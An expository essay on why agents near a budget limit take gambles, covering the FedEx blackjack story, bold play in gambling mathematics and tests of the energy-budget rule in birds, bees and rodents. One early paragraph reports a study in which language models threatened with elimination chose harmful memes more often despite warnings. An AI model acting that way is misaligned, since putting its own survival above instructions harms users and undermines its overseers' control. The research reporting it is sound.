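# When budget-constrained agents turn risk-seeking near their limits

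## What it means to be near a limit, and what counts as risk-seeking

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm, a foraging bird or a computer program. Most agents depend on a stock of something, such as money, energy or time, and their situation often changes abruptly when that stock reaches a certain level. For example, a firm goes bankrupt, a bird starves, or an operator shuts a program off. Agents close to such a level sometimes take gambles that they would turn down if they had more left. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied this behaviour and explain it in different ways.

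In the early 1970s, the parcel company Federal Express had $5,000 left and owed its fuel suppliers $24,000 on Monday. General Dynamics, a defence contractor, had just declined to invest. Fred Smith, the founder, flew to Las Vegas instead of going home and won $27,000 at blackjack. Priceonomics tells the story from a memoir by Roger Frock, then the chief operating officer, who found $32,000 in the account on Monday. When Frock asked how he could have taken the last $5,000, Smith, as Frock remembers it, shrugged and answered, "What difference did it make?" The planes could not have flown without fuel anyway.

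By the usual standard this was a bad bet, because blackjack favours the casino against an ordinary player and so the trip lowered the company's expected cash. Even at fair odds, no betting system has more than a 5 in 24 chance, or about 21%, of turning $5,000 into $24,000. Smith was likely to lose, and the story would not be famous if he had. Only Smith knew the details, and he later played the episode down. Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack* quotes him as saying that the money "wasn't decisive". But his reasoning holds on its own premise. If the company would be grounded on Monday with either $5,000 or nothing, losing the $5,000 would leave it no worse off.

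When does being nearly out of something push an agent towards gambles like this one, when does it make the agent more careful, and why? The evidence is mixed even among language models. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put language models into a simulated market for internet memes. Under the threat of elimination, all ten models picked harmful memes more often, although the instructions warned that such memes might be removed. Yet *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models grew more cautious when their own resources ran short.

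### Requirements, floors and caps

Smith's weekend illustrates most of the terms we need. The *budget* is the stock an agent can still lose or spend, which for Smith was $5,000. The *requirement* is the level the agent must reach by a deadline, and his was $24,000. The *shortfall* is the gap between the requirement and what the agent has or can expect to have. Smith had no other income in sight, so his shortfall was $19,000. The *horizon* is the time, or the number of decisions, that remains, and Smith had one weekend.

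A *limit* is any level at which something changes abruptly for the agent. People use the word for at least three different things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

A requirement is a limit that an agent must reach by a deadline. In the pure case, being below it before the deadline does no harm, and exceeding it is worth no more than just reaching it. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (2014 edition), the classic mathematical treatment, Dubins and Savage imagine a person in a casino who has $1,000 and needs $10,000 by morning, and for whom anything less is worthless.

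A *floor* is a limit the agent must stay above, because reaching it ends the agent's activity. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) formalizes this for bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. At each step the agent adds its latest gain or loss to its budget. If the sum is zero or less, the budget becomes zero and stays there. The floor has no deadline, so the agent can hit it at any step, and it then forfeits whatever it would have earned in the remaining steps.

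A *cap* is a limit on some cost that the agent incurs while pursuing something else. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for each parcel it moves, and its designer permits a certain number of collisions a month. The robot isn't trying to accumulate or conserve collisions, and it can keep moving parcels after it exceeds the cap. How a cap affects the robot's risk-taking depends on how the designer defines it, for instance as a limit on average cost or on CVaR, the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, say.

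At Federal Express the requirement and the floor nearly coincided, since missing the fuel payment might have ended the company, but often they are far apart. The high-pressure prompt in *MemeEconomy* sets a target of 50,000 and an elimination threshold of 10,000. An agent holding 12,000 and another holding 48,000 are both near a limit, but they face different stakes if each is offered an even chance of winning or losing 3,000. The poorer agent would risk elimination for a win that still leaves it 35,000 short of the target. The richer one would reach the target if it won and be in no danger of elimination if it lost. Predicting what these agents do requires knowing which limit is near and which one matters to them. Sakib and colleagues name the elimination rule as the main driver of the behaviour they saw, ahead of the reward or the threatening language.

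### How a curved payoff makes variance matter

*Variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely outcomes are spread. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, describes how biologists typically test whether an animal responds to it. The animal chooses between a feeding option that always gives three seeds and one that gives none or six with equal probability. Both average three seeds, but the variance is zero for the steady option and nine for the variable one. An animal that prefers the steady option is risk-averse, one that prefers the variable option is risk-prone, and one that cares only about its average intake should have no preference.

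Now suppose the bird's ultimate benefit from the seeds, such as surviving offspring, does not rise linearly with their number. We hold the value of no seeds at 0 and the value of six at 5, and vary only the value of three.

| Shape of the payoff | Value of 0 seeds | Value of 3 seeds | Value of 6 seeds | Average value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Neither |
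| Bends downward (concave) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | Three for certain |
| Bends upward (convex) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | None or six |

The gamble is worth 2.5 in every row because a bird that takes it never ends up with three seeds. Only the value of the safe option changes. The safe option is better when the first three seeds provide most of the benefit of six, and the gamble is better when three seeds provide very little and six provide a lot.

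The general statement is *Jensen's inequality*. For a convex function f and an uncertain quantity X, the average of f(X) is at least as large as f of the average of X; for a concave function, the inequality is reversed. So an agent can be neutral about risk in what it ultimately values and still look risk-seeking to an observer who counts seeds or dollars. The bird in the bottom row, for example, is only maximising an average. A requirement is an extreme case of a bent payoff, in which the payoff is nothing below a certain level and everything from that level on. The biologists' energy-budget rule comes from such a bend. Under this rule, a hungry animal should prefer variable food when steady food would not be enough for it to survive.

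### A taste for risk, and a situation that rewards it

Economists usually explain a person's attitude to risk by the curvature of their utility function. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, describe a risk averter as someone with a concave utility function, for whom each further dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. Someone with a convex utility function has a taste for risk that persists from one situation to the next. But the rules that turn results into consequences can also be curved. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, describes investment managers who share in gains much more than in losses, whereas bank managers a generation earlier drew largely fixed salaries and feared a run by depositors. He attributes their different attitudes to risk to the shape of their pay, which implies that swapping their contracts should also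 swap their attitudes.

The two sources are easier to separate in artificial agents, because a designer has to specify the agent's objective. The ruin-averse agent in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* maximises its expected gain minus a penalty, which is the probability of ruin times a number. The designer picks that number, and so builds a taste into the objective. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, include no such taste. Their agent maximises expected total reward, and the game ends when it hits a floor at zero.

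One of their examples is a game with two coins. A silver coin pays $1 for certain, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance, for an average payoff of zero. A player with plenty of money should always take silver. A player with $1 cannot lose more than this remaining budget, a condition economists call limited liability. With three rounds to go, this player's best plan starts with gold, which leads to an average final holding of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds to go, the best plan starts with silver. The two games differ only in the number of rounds, so a taste for risk cannot explain the switch.

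A single choice seldom shows whether an agent took a risk because of its situation or because it likes risk. A better test is to change the agent's circumstances and see whether the preference goes away. Nobody ran that test on Smith. His reply to Frock points to the situation, but one investor remembered him as "about as entrepreneurial as they come", and a person like that might have played blackjack even with a full bank account.

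Risk-seeking behaviour ordinarily means choosing the more variable of two options although its mean is no better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead call an agent risk-seeking if it ranks actions only by their good outcomes, weighted by probability, and ignores how bad the bad ones are. They acknowledge that this departs from the standard notion, and the difference can be large. An agent that chooses a certain $6 over the gold coin meets their definition, because $6 is more than half of $10, even though it has chosen the option with no risk.

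### Three grades of risk-seeking

Risk-seeking behaviour, by the ordinary definition, can be mild, costly or catastrophic. These grades are worth separating because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Mild* risk-seeking is a preference for more variance at an equal mean. The bird that picks none-or-six over three shows it, and gives up no food on average. The precise concept is the *mean-preserving spread*, which Rothschild and Stiglitz define as a shift of probability from the middle of a distribution to both tails that leaves the mean unchanged. They prove that this is equivalent to two other natural ideas of "riskier": adding pure noise to an outcome, and making it less attractive to every risk averter.

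*Costly* risk-seeking means accepting a lower mean for more variance. The person who needs $10,000 by morning has to do this if the casino offers only unfavourable bets. Suppose the only bet is red on an American roulette wheel, which pays even money and wins 18 times in 38. Dubins and Savage show that an optimal strategy is bold play, which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. So the gambler, while winning, stakes $1,000, then $2,000, then $4,000. With $8,000, the gambler stakes only the $2,000 needed to reach the target. If that bet loses, the gambler stakes $4,000 of the remaining $6,000, and if that loses too, stakes the last $2,000 and continues in the same way.

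Siegrist's article *How to Gamble If You Must* gives an equation for F(x), the chance of reaching the target, where x is the gambler's money as a fraction of the target and p is the chance of winning one bet. F(x) = pF(2x) when x is at most one half, and F(x) = p + (1 − p)F(2x − 1) when it is more, with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. For x = 0.1 and p = 18/38, F(x) is about 8.2%. A gambler who starts with $1,000 and aims for $10,000 therefore leaves with $819 on average, and so pays an average of $181 for a chance at the target. Betting a dollar at a time is far worse, because the house has an edge on each of thousands of bets and the gambler is almost certain to go broke before reaching the target.

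*Catastrophic* risk-seeking means accepting a *tail risk*, a small probability of a very large loss. Rajan adds that such risks typically pay well the rest of the time, which makes them the easiest kind for a manager to conceal from investors. Variance detects them poorly. Suppose an agent can choose between two bets that both average zero. In the open bet, it wins or loses $10 on a coin toss, and the variance is 100. In the hidden bet, it wins $1 with probability 99% and loses $99 with probability 1%, and the variance is 99. The hidden bet has slightly lower variance, yet someone whom a $50 loss would ruin should much prefer the coin toss. Rothschild and Stiglitz make the general point that two options can have the same mean and yet some risk-averse people will prefer the one with the higher variance. This cannot happen when the higher-variance option is a mean-preserving spread of the other,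 but neither bet here is a spread of the other. The hidden bet is also easy to conceal, because an agent that takes it once a day has roughly a three-in-four chance of reporting thirty gains in a row.

An agent's choice between the two bets can depend on the size of its shortfall. If it must gain $10 by tonight and has time for only one bet, only the coin can win enough. If it needs just $1, the coin wins enough half the time and the hidden bet does so 99 times in 100.

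## Targets that must be met: why a shortfall favours variance

Someone who must have $10 by tonight cares only about the chance that a bet pays at least $10. The bet's average and variance matter only through their effect on that chance. Biologists worked out the consequences for small birds that must store enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night, and mathematicians separately did so for gamblers who need a certain sum. In both cases, the best choice depends on whether the cautious option can be expected to reach the target.

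### The energy-budget rule

Early foraging models assumed that an animal maximises its average rate of energy intake and so ignores variance. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, counts this as a failure, because real animals do have preferences between foods that differ only in variability.

Suppose instead that a bird needs more than R units of energy at dusk and wants only to maximise its chance of having them. Its energy at dusk follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance). Stephens and Charnov (1982), in *Optimal foraging*, justified the bell curve by showing that total intake approaches it over time if the bird comes across food at random at a constant average rate. The bird's chance of surviving the night is then

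1 − Φ(z), where z = (R − μ)/σ.

Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Here z is the gap between the requirement and the average outcome, measured in standard deviations, and the bird should pick the option with the lowest z. Biologists call this the *z-score model*, which David Stephens published in 1981.

*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) shows that if the mean stays the same, z changes with σ at the rate (μ − R)/σ². This rate is positive when μ is above R, so more variability raises z and the chance of death, but it is negative when μ is below R, so more variability lowers both. This gives the energy-budget rule, under which the bird should take the steadiest food when its expected energy is enough for the night and the most variable food when it is not.

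Here is the model with a requirement of 100.

| Mean | Standard deviation | z | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 2 | 2% |
| 90 | 20 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 85 | 20 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 110 | 5 | −2 | 98% |
| 110 | 20 | −0.5 | 69% |

A bird that expects 90 units will almost certainly die if it eats the steady food. The variable food with the same mean gives it nearly a one-in-three chance of surviving. In the third row, the bird gives up 5 units on average and is still ten times as likely to survive as it would be on the steady food with a mean of 90. It could give up much more, because the variable food is the better choice as long as its mean is above 60, where its z reaches 2, the same as the steady food's.

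Stephens and Charnov gave a graphical solution for cases like this, where the mean and variance change together. On a graph of mean against standard deviation, options with the same z lie on the straight line μ = R − zσ, which meets the vertical axis at R. The bird should choose the option on the line with the steepest upward slope. In their worked example, the diet with the highest average intake and the diet with the lowest risk of starvation were similar, so watching a bird feed in such a habitat would reveal little about which of the two it was pursuing.

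The rule depends on the reserves the bird expects to have at dusk, not on how hungry it is now. A bird that has 20 units in the morning and expects to find 90 more should choose the steady food. A bird that has 40 and expects to find 50 should choose the variable food, even though it starts with twice as much.

### Bold and timid play

The gambler's problem leads to the same conclusion. A gambler has $50, needs $100, and can make even-money bets until she reaches $100 or goes broke. Bold play, which Dubins and Savage proved optimal in unfavourable games, means staking the whole $50 at once. The alternative, timid play, is to keep making small bets of a fixed size.

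| Bets | 45% chance of winning each bet | 50% chance | 55% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet of $50 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Repeated bets of $10 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Repeated bets of $1 | 0.004% | 50% | 99.996% |

She is $50 short in every cell of this table, but the best strategy in the left column is the worst in the right column.

Bet size matters because it changes how much money she stakes in total. She finishes with either $100 or nothing, so her percentage chance of success equals the average number of dollars she finishes with. At a 45% chance of winning each bet, she loses an average of 10 cents per dollar staked. A single $50 bet therefore costs her $5 on average and leaves $45. With $10 bets, the game lasts about 23 bets on average, by a formula in *How to Gamble If You Must*. She stakes about $232, loses about $23 of it, and finishes with an average of $27. At a 55% chance,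 the game lasts just as long, but she gains an average of 10 cents per dollar staked, so the same $232 adds about $23 to her $50.

Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a page of an online probability text, also shows that in a game that isn't favourable, no strategy can succeed more often than the ratio of the starting money to the target, which was 5 in 24 for Fred Smith. In a favourable game without a minimum bet, there is no best strategy, because a gambler can always get closer to certain success by making smaller bets. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) recounts Ross's proof that when a favourable game does have a minimum bet, betting the minimum every time is optimal. At exactly fair odds, the size of the bets makes no difference, and Whelan (2025) finds that this is roughly true even of long-shot bets that pay several times the stake.

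*Continuous-Time Red and Black* extends the result to an agent that can adjust both its average gain per unit of time, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, at every moment. If there is no deadline, the agent should choose the option with the highest μ/σ². More variance therefore helps when every option loses money on average, because it brings the negative ratio closer to zero, but hurts when the options make money on average, because it lowers the ratio.

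A shortfall justifies a gamble only when the steady route is unlikely to close it. The gambler facing a 45% chance and the bird expecting 90 units should both take the larger risk, because they will probably fall short if they take the steady route. The gambler with a 55% chance is just as far from her target but should be patient, provided she has the time.

An observer can't always tell from the size of a bet whether a gambler is playing optimally, either. *Random* shows that an unfavourable game has infinitely many optimal strategies. Suppose a gambler has $62.50, wants $100, and wins each bet 45% of the time. She can stake $37.50 on the next bet, as bold play requires, or only $12.50. Either way, she has a 56% chance of reaching $100 if she plays optimally afterwards.

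### Four premises

The argument for gambling is strongest when falling short by a little is as bad as falling short by a lot, the deadline is fixed, the agent knows the odds, and at least one gamble is big enough to reach the target.

Shepp (2009) presents the gambler's problem as a debt to the mafia, who will kill anyone who doesn't repay it in full. Competitive games have the same all-or-nothing structure. *Thresholded Rewards* studies planning in timed games where only a win, a loss or a tie counts at the end, so the best way to play for a win can differ from the best way to maximise the expected score.

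Most creditors, though, would rather recover $99 of a $100 debt than nothing. Suppose the harm to our bird is proportional to the number of units it lacks at dusk, and zero if it has enough. At a mean of 90, the steady food leaves it about 10 units short on average, and the variable food about 14. The variable food still meets the requirement far more often, but its shortfalls on bad nights are much larger, and a surplus on a good night is worth nothing. On this measure, variance always increases the average harm, even when the mean is below the requirement. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) covers intermediate cases for investors with a financial goal, by letting the size of the shortfall count to different degrees.

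A second requirement can also change which option is better. Lim and colleagues discuss a model in which a bird needs one level of energy to survive and a higher one to breed. In one of their cases, survival takes 1 unit, breeding takes 3, and the bird expects 2.9. Steady food guarantees survival but rules out breeding. Variable food with a standard deviation of 1 gives the bird a 97% chance of surviving and a 46% chance of breeding. If the two goals matter equally, the bird should gamble, even though it expects far more energy than it needs to survive the night. An observer who knew only about the survival requirement would think the bird was violating the energy-budget rule.

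A deadline can turn a favourable game into one that calls for a large bet. Suppose the gambler with a 55% chance of winning each bet has time for only five. If she bets $10 at a time, she must win all five, which happens 5% of the time, whereas a single $50 bet succeeds 55% of the time. A deadline changes less in unfavourable games, where *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* shows that bold play remains optimal. Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, found a financial equivalent. With a single stock to invest in, the strategy that maximises the chance of reaching a given level of wealth by a set date amounts to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the stock finishes above a certain price and nothing otherwise.

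The target may also grow with every bet, as a debt does with interest. Chen (2012) reports that bold play then remains optimal for unfavourable even-money bets, but can be suboptimal when a winning bet pays at other odds, even though the growing target gives the gambler an extra reason to hurry.

The best strategy reverses at 50%, so a gambler who doesn't know her odds may choose the wrong one. In our example, if she mistakes 45% for 55%, or the reverse, she chooses wrongly between one $50 bet and repeated $10 bets, and her chance of success falls by 18 percentage points. However, Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the odds are. One can see how this is possible if tiny bets are allowed and time is unlimited, because she can test her odds first. Four hundred one-cent bets are enough to tell 45%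 from 55% with about 98% reliability, and they cost her 40 cents on average if her odds are 45%. A bird with an hour left before dusk doesn't have time for such a test.

A cap on bets can lower the gambler's chance of reaching her target. If the casino in our example accepts no bet above $10, the gambler with a 45% chance can do no better than bet $10 each time, and her chance drops from 45% to 27%. For other caps, *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) showed that betting as much as possible isn't always best. Schweinsberg explains why, and the argument is easy to follow in dollars. Suppose the cap is $30 and the gambler has $49. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19, and three wins in a row then take her only to $38, $68 and $98. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins take her to $40, $70 and $100. When wins are very rare, the need for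 a fourth win outweighs the benefit of staking the extra dollar. The correction is small, though, and she should still make large bets.

Even a large gamble does little for an agent that is too far behind. Lim and colleagues compare variable food with steady food at different means. With our requirement of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, variable food raises the chance of survival from zero to 48% for a bird that expects 99 units, to 31% for one that expects 90, and to 0.6% for one that expects 50. Above the requirement the effect reverses, so a bird that expects 101 units lowers its chance of survival by 48 percentage points if it chooses variable food. Lim and colleagues conclude that natural selection should produce strong preferences close to the requirement and weak ones far from it, where the choice has little effect on survival.

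That sudden reversal at the requirement occurs only if the steady option never varies. If it has a standard deviation of 5, as in the earlier table, the two foods are equally good for a bird that expects exactly 100. The gamble then helps most when the bird expects about 91, raising its chance of meeting the requirement by 29 percentage points. It makes little difference to an agent that is very close to its requirement or very far below it.

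### Animals that choose more than once

The z-score model also requires that the bird choose one food in the morning and stay with it all day, a premise Stephens did not state. *Risk-Sensitive Foraging* (McNamara and Houston, 1992) reviews what happens when the bird can switch foods at any time.

If both foods have the same mean, the best policy extends the original rule. At each moment the bird should add its current reserves to what it can expect to find before dusk, then choose the variable food if the total is below the requirement and the steady food if it is above. A bird that gets lucky can therefore switch to the steady food and protect its gains. Suppose a bird's expected total in the morning exactly equals the requirement. If it can choose only once, it survives half the time with either food. If it can switch freely, its chance of survival is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the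 standard deviations of the steady and the variable food. With our values of 5 and 20, this is 80%.

The rule changes more when starvation can occur at any moment, because the bird must then keep its reserves above zero throughout as well as meet its requirement. Suppose an animal forages without a deadline, gains energy on average, and dies if its reserves hit zero. In each period its reserves rise by one unit with probability p and fall by one unit with probability q. If it starts with x units, its chance of ever starving is (q/p)ˣ. Suppose one food has p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, and another has p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. Both provide 0.1 units per period on average, but an animal with 3 units in reserve eventually starves 30% of the time on the first and 51% of the time on the second. The first food, which varies less, is better at every level of reserves, including a single unit. The animal has no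 target to reach by a certain time, and because it gains energy on average, it only has to avoid a run of bad luck.

If an animal loses energy on average whichever food it eats, the size of the loss can determine which food gives the lower death rate. McNamara and Houston calculate death rates for an animal that can store at most 20 units of energy. When the average loss is 0.02 units per period, an animal restricted to a low-variance food dies at a rate of 27.9 per 10,000 periods, compared with 37.5 on a high-variance food. When the average loss is 0.04, the low-variance food gives the higher rate, 90.9 compared with 51.6, because steady losses of that size lead more surely to starvation. An animal that can switch between the foods has a lower death rate than one restricted to either, at 14.8 for the smaller loss and 29.4 for the larger.

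The results for these and several other situations are as follows. "Sufficient" food is food that provides a net gain on average.

| Situation | Very low reserves | Low reserves | High reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs enough at dusk, cannot starve earlier | Variable | Variable | Steady |
| Can starve at any time, no nights, sufficient food | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| The same, with insufficient food | Sometimes variable | Sometimes variable | Steady |
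| Can starve by day or night, sufficient food, near dusk | Steady | Variable | Steady |
| The same, near dawn | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Surplus food goes into offspring, sufficient food, other causes of death | Steady | Steady | Variable |

The row for an animal near dusk combines a requirement with a floor. An animal with very low reserves should avoid risk because it could starve before nightfall. With somewhat more, it will probably last until dusk but not until morning, so it should gamble. Earlier in the day, it still has time to build up the reserves it needs by feeding steadily. Interruptions to feeding can have a similar effect. In an example that McNamara and Houston take from a study of shrews by Barnard and colleagues, an animal that may be unable to feed for a while should be cautious at very low reserves, gamble at intermediate ones to build up a buffer, and be cautious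 again at higher ones.

The last row is nearly the opposite of the energy-budget rule. In this model the animal can store only so much energy, and any food beyond that becomes offspring. The animal may die at any time from causes other than hunger, so it gains by taking a chance on reproducing now if its reserves are nearly full, but must first stay alive if they are low. If the food is insufficient on average, the variable option is better at all levels of reserves in the same model. McNamara and Houston conclude that no prediction about risk is universal and that biologists need to know what the energy is for.

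They also ask how strongly natural selection would favour gambling in the situations that call for it. In the model with days and nights and sufficient food, an animal that always chose the steady option would die only slightly more often than one that followed the best policy, while one that always chose the variable option would die much more often. Choosing the steady food at the wrong moment can be very harmful to an animal that is about to run short at dusk, but few animals reach that state, because those that do are likely to die overnight. Evolution therefore has much less opportunity to produce a readiness to gamble than a habit of caution.

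## Tests of the energy-budget rule in animals

The first biologists to test whether animals gamble when short of food found that a small North American songbird, the yellow-eyed junco, does. Natural selection might not have produced this tendency if animals rarely survive the situations that call for it. In 1980, Caraco, Martindale and Whittam let juncos choose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave a varying number with the same average. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers used these choices to estimate how much each number of seeds was worth to a bird. Each extra seed was worth less than the one before when the birds had plenty of food, and more than the one before when they had too little, as the energy-budget rule requires.

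### Juncos on short rations

A year later, *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reported a fuller test on four birds of a related species. Caraco kept them at 10 °C with the lights on for ten hours a day. A bird needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 for the rest of the day. Caraco then withheld food for one, two or four hours before feeding the bird at a fixed hourly rate.

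In each experiment, one feeder gave a constant number of seeds, such as two, and the other gave either of two numbers, such as none or four, with equal chance. The bird first had 24 trials with only one feeder open at a time, to learn what each offered, and then made 25 free choices. Caraco counted a preference if the bird chose the same feeder at least 18 times.

| Budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Total by lights-out (602 needed) | Steady food preferred | No clear preference | Variable food preferred |
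|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The 84 experiments used only four birds, and only two of them faced both the positive and the negative budget. Those two had the positive budget first, and they switched from mostly preferring steady food to mostly preferring variable food when the budget became negative. Caraco then moved them to the balanced budget, and they partly switched back. They preferred the steady food in 7 of 19 experiments, after never preferring it in 16 experiments on the negative budget. This partial reversal makes it less likely that their tastes simply drifted over the season.

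In 1990, Caraco and other colleagues returned to yellow-eyed juncos and varied the birds' energy needs by changing the temperature. Bateson calls this experiment the clearest demonstration of the effect. The birds always chose between three seeds for certain and an even chance of none or six. At 19 °C, three seeds per trial were enough for a bird to maintain its weight, and the juncos preferred the certain three. At 1 °C, three seeds were not enough, and they preferred the gamble.

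### Were the gambles large enough to help?

Under the energy-budget rule, a gamble is worth taking only if a win could bring the bird up to its energy requirement. Checking this condition against Caraco's published figures for dark-eyed juncos raises a problem for the rule.

At 60 seeds an hour, a bird on the negative budget that always chose none-or-eight over a certain four would get about 67 of these gambles before the lights went out. Its total would average 270 seeds, with a standard deviation of only about 33, because good and bad luck mostly cancel over so many draws. A total of 602 would be ten standard deviations above that average, which is practically impossible. The choice mattered almost as little on the positive budget. A bird that always took none-or-ten over a certain five would still end about 300 seeds above its requirement on average, with a standard deviation of 67. Only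 on the balanced budget could the choice of feeder plausibly have decided whether a bird got enough, and the birds were most often indifferent on that budget.

A junco eats 602 seeds to keep its weight constant, but it could probably survive on fewer, because a bird can lose some weight overnight and live. Still, the survival requirement would have to be below about 340 seeds for the variable food to offer even a small chance of meeting it. The juncos' strong preferences are therefore hard to explain as a calculation of that evening's odds. Perhaps they follow a simpler habit, such as trying the less predictable source when food is arriving too slowly. This could help in the wild, where a lucky find may be worth much more than eight seeds.

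One of Caraco's reviewers raised a different doubt, noting that the experiments imitate a good environment that suddenly turns bad. A bird in an environment that is always poor might do better to reduce its energy needs, if it can, and stay cautious. Caraco accepted that a strict link between energy budgets and risk could be an oversimplification.

### Starlings and coal tits

European starlings, which are larger than juncos, have given the rule little support. In 1991, Reboreda and Kacelnik found that starlings that got less food from the same feeder were more inclined to take risks. This fits the rule but is only a correlation, because they did not manipulate how much each bird ate. Brito e Abreu and Kacelnik manipulated food intake in 1999, and Bateson reports that the birds' energy budget had no effect on their preferences.

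Food can also vary in when it arrives, and because a foraging day has a fixed length, the energy-budget rule should apply to this kind of risk too. Bateson and Kacelnik (1997), in *Starlings' preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food*, tested this with 12 starlings. Each choice led to six small portions of food. The fixed option had the same wait before each portion, while the variable option had waits of either 3 or 18 seconds, averaging 10.5. They lengthened the fixed wait whenever a bird chose the fixed option and shortened it whenever the bird chose the variable one, until the bird was indifferent between the two. A bird that is indifferent at a fixed wait of less than 10.5 seconds is risk-prone, because it values the variable waits as if they were shorter than their average.

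The starlings were risk-prone at first, when they ate about 1.0 gram of food an hour and needed 1.38. The researchers then doubled every portion. This raised intake to 1.52 grams an hour and made the negative energy budget positive, but the birds' preferences did not change significantly.

The same experiment had a second part. For half of the birds, the variable waits came in a fixed order of 3, 18, 3, 18, 3 and 18 seconds. These always add up to 63 seconds, so the option involved no risk. The birds learned the order, pecking fastest about 3 seconds into the short waits and about 18 seconds into the long ones. A bird that followed the energy-budget rule should have treated this option like a fixed wait of 10.5 seconds. These starlings still preferred it to the fixed wait, although less strongly than the other group preferred the unpredictable version. Much of the apparent preference for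 risky delays must therefore have another cause. Impatience is one candidate, because the first wait in the variable option was always short in both groups.

Bautista, Martin and colleagues (2001), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging in Coal Tits*, suspected that earlier tests with delays had used birds that were too large. Those species weighed between 82 and 354 grams, and larger birds can live on their reserves for longer. A coal tit weighs about 9 grams and can starve within hours. The researchers tested four coal tits for 15 days at 24 °C, when the birds gained a little weight, and for 15 days at 14 °C, when they lost weight every day. One feeder delivered food after either 3 or 30 seconds, averaging 16.5 seconds. The other had a fixed delay, which the researchers adjusted until the bird was indifferent between the two feeders.

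In the cold, all four tits were risk-prone, with an average point of indifference of 8.5 seconds. In the warmth, three were still risk-prone, but the fourth was clearly risk-averse, with a point of indifference of 29 seconds. All four liked the variable feeder more in the cold, as the rule predicts, but the change in budget reversed only one bird's preference.

The stakes were again tiny. The birds received about 60 portions a day. Even if all of them had come from the variable feeder, luck would typically have changed the total waiting time by less than two minutes in a nine-hour day. No run of short delays could have saved a starving coal tit. The effect of the cold is real, but it could be due to a hungry bird's eagerness for quick food rather than its odds of survival.

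### Bees, hummingbirds and mammals

Bumblebees are among the few other animals whose attitude to variable food seems to depend on their energy supply. Buchkremer and Reinhold (2010), in *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, list Cartar and Dill's 1990 work on them alongside the junco studies. But a worker bee forages for its colony, and Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, point out that evolutionary success in social insects depends on colony growth as well as on individual deaths, so a curve of how long a hungry bee survives doesn't measure the value of food to it.

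Rufous hummingbirds weigh about 3.5 grams and feed every 10 to 15 minutes from dawn to dusk, so they ought to be ideal subjects. When Hurly and Oseen offered them three options with the same average and different variances, they preferred the one with intermediate variance. The energy-budget rule doesn't predict this, because it always favours either the least or the most variable option. Hurly explained the result in 2003 with the model in which a bird needs more energy to breed than to survive. A bird between those two levels can choose moderate variance for a chance of breeding without much danger of starving. The explanation is plausible, but a model with two requirements can fit many more patterns than a model with one. Houston and Rosenström say that the best evidence for the two-requirement model would be a preference for intermediate variance or two switches in preference as conditions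 improve.

A bird's social position can also affect its preference for risk. In *Social class influences degree of variance sensitivity in wild Siberian jays*, Ratikainen, Wright and Kazem (2010) trained wild birds to use feeders that differed only in how much the rewards varied. Houston and Rosenström report that the breeding birds preferred high variance and unrelated subordinates preferred low variance.

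In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* (2011), Leblond and colleagues gave mice a choice between a lever with a steady sucrose reward and one with a variable reward of the same average. Mice with free access to food and water were indifferent, but mice deprived of either became strongly risk-averse, the opposite of what the rule seems to require. The researchers conclude that this falsifies the rule if a negative budget simply means deprivation. However, the rule concerns the reserves an animal can expect to have at the deadline, and a hungry laboratory mouse that always gets its meal after the session may not face a shortfall. The result still counts against the popular version of the rule, in which hunger makes animals risk-seeking.

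A poor environment made rats less risk-averse but not risk-seeking. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) describes rats that moved between food patches, some with steadier rewards than others. When travel between patches was short, and food therefore plentiful, the rats spent less time in the risky patches. When travel took longer, they spent equal time in both kinds.

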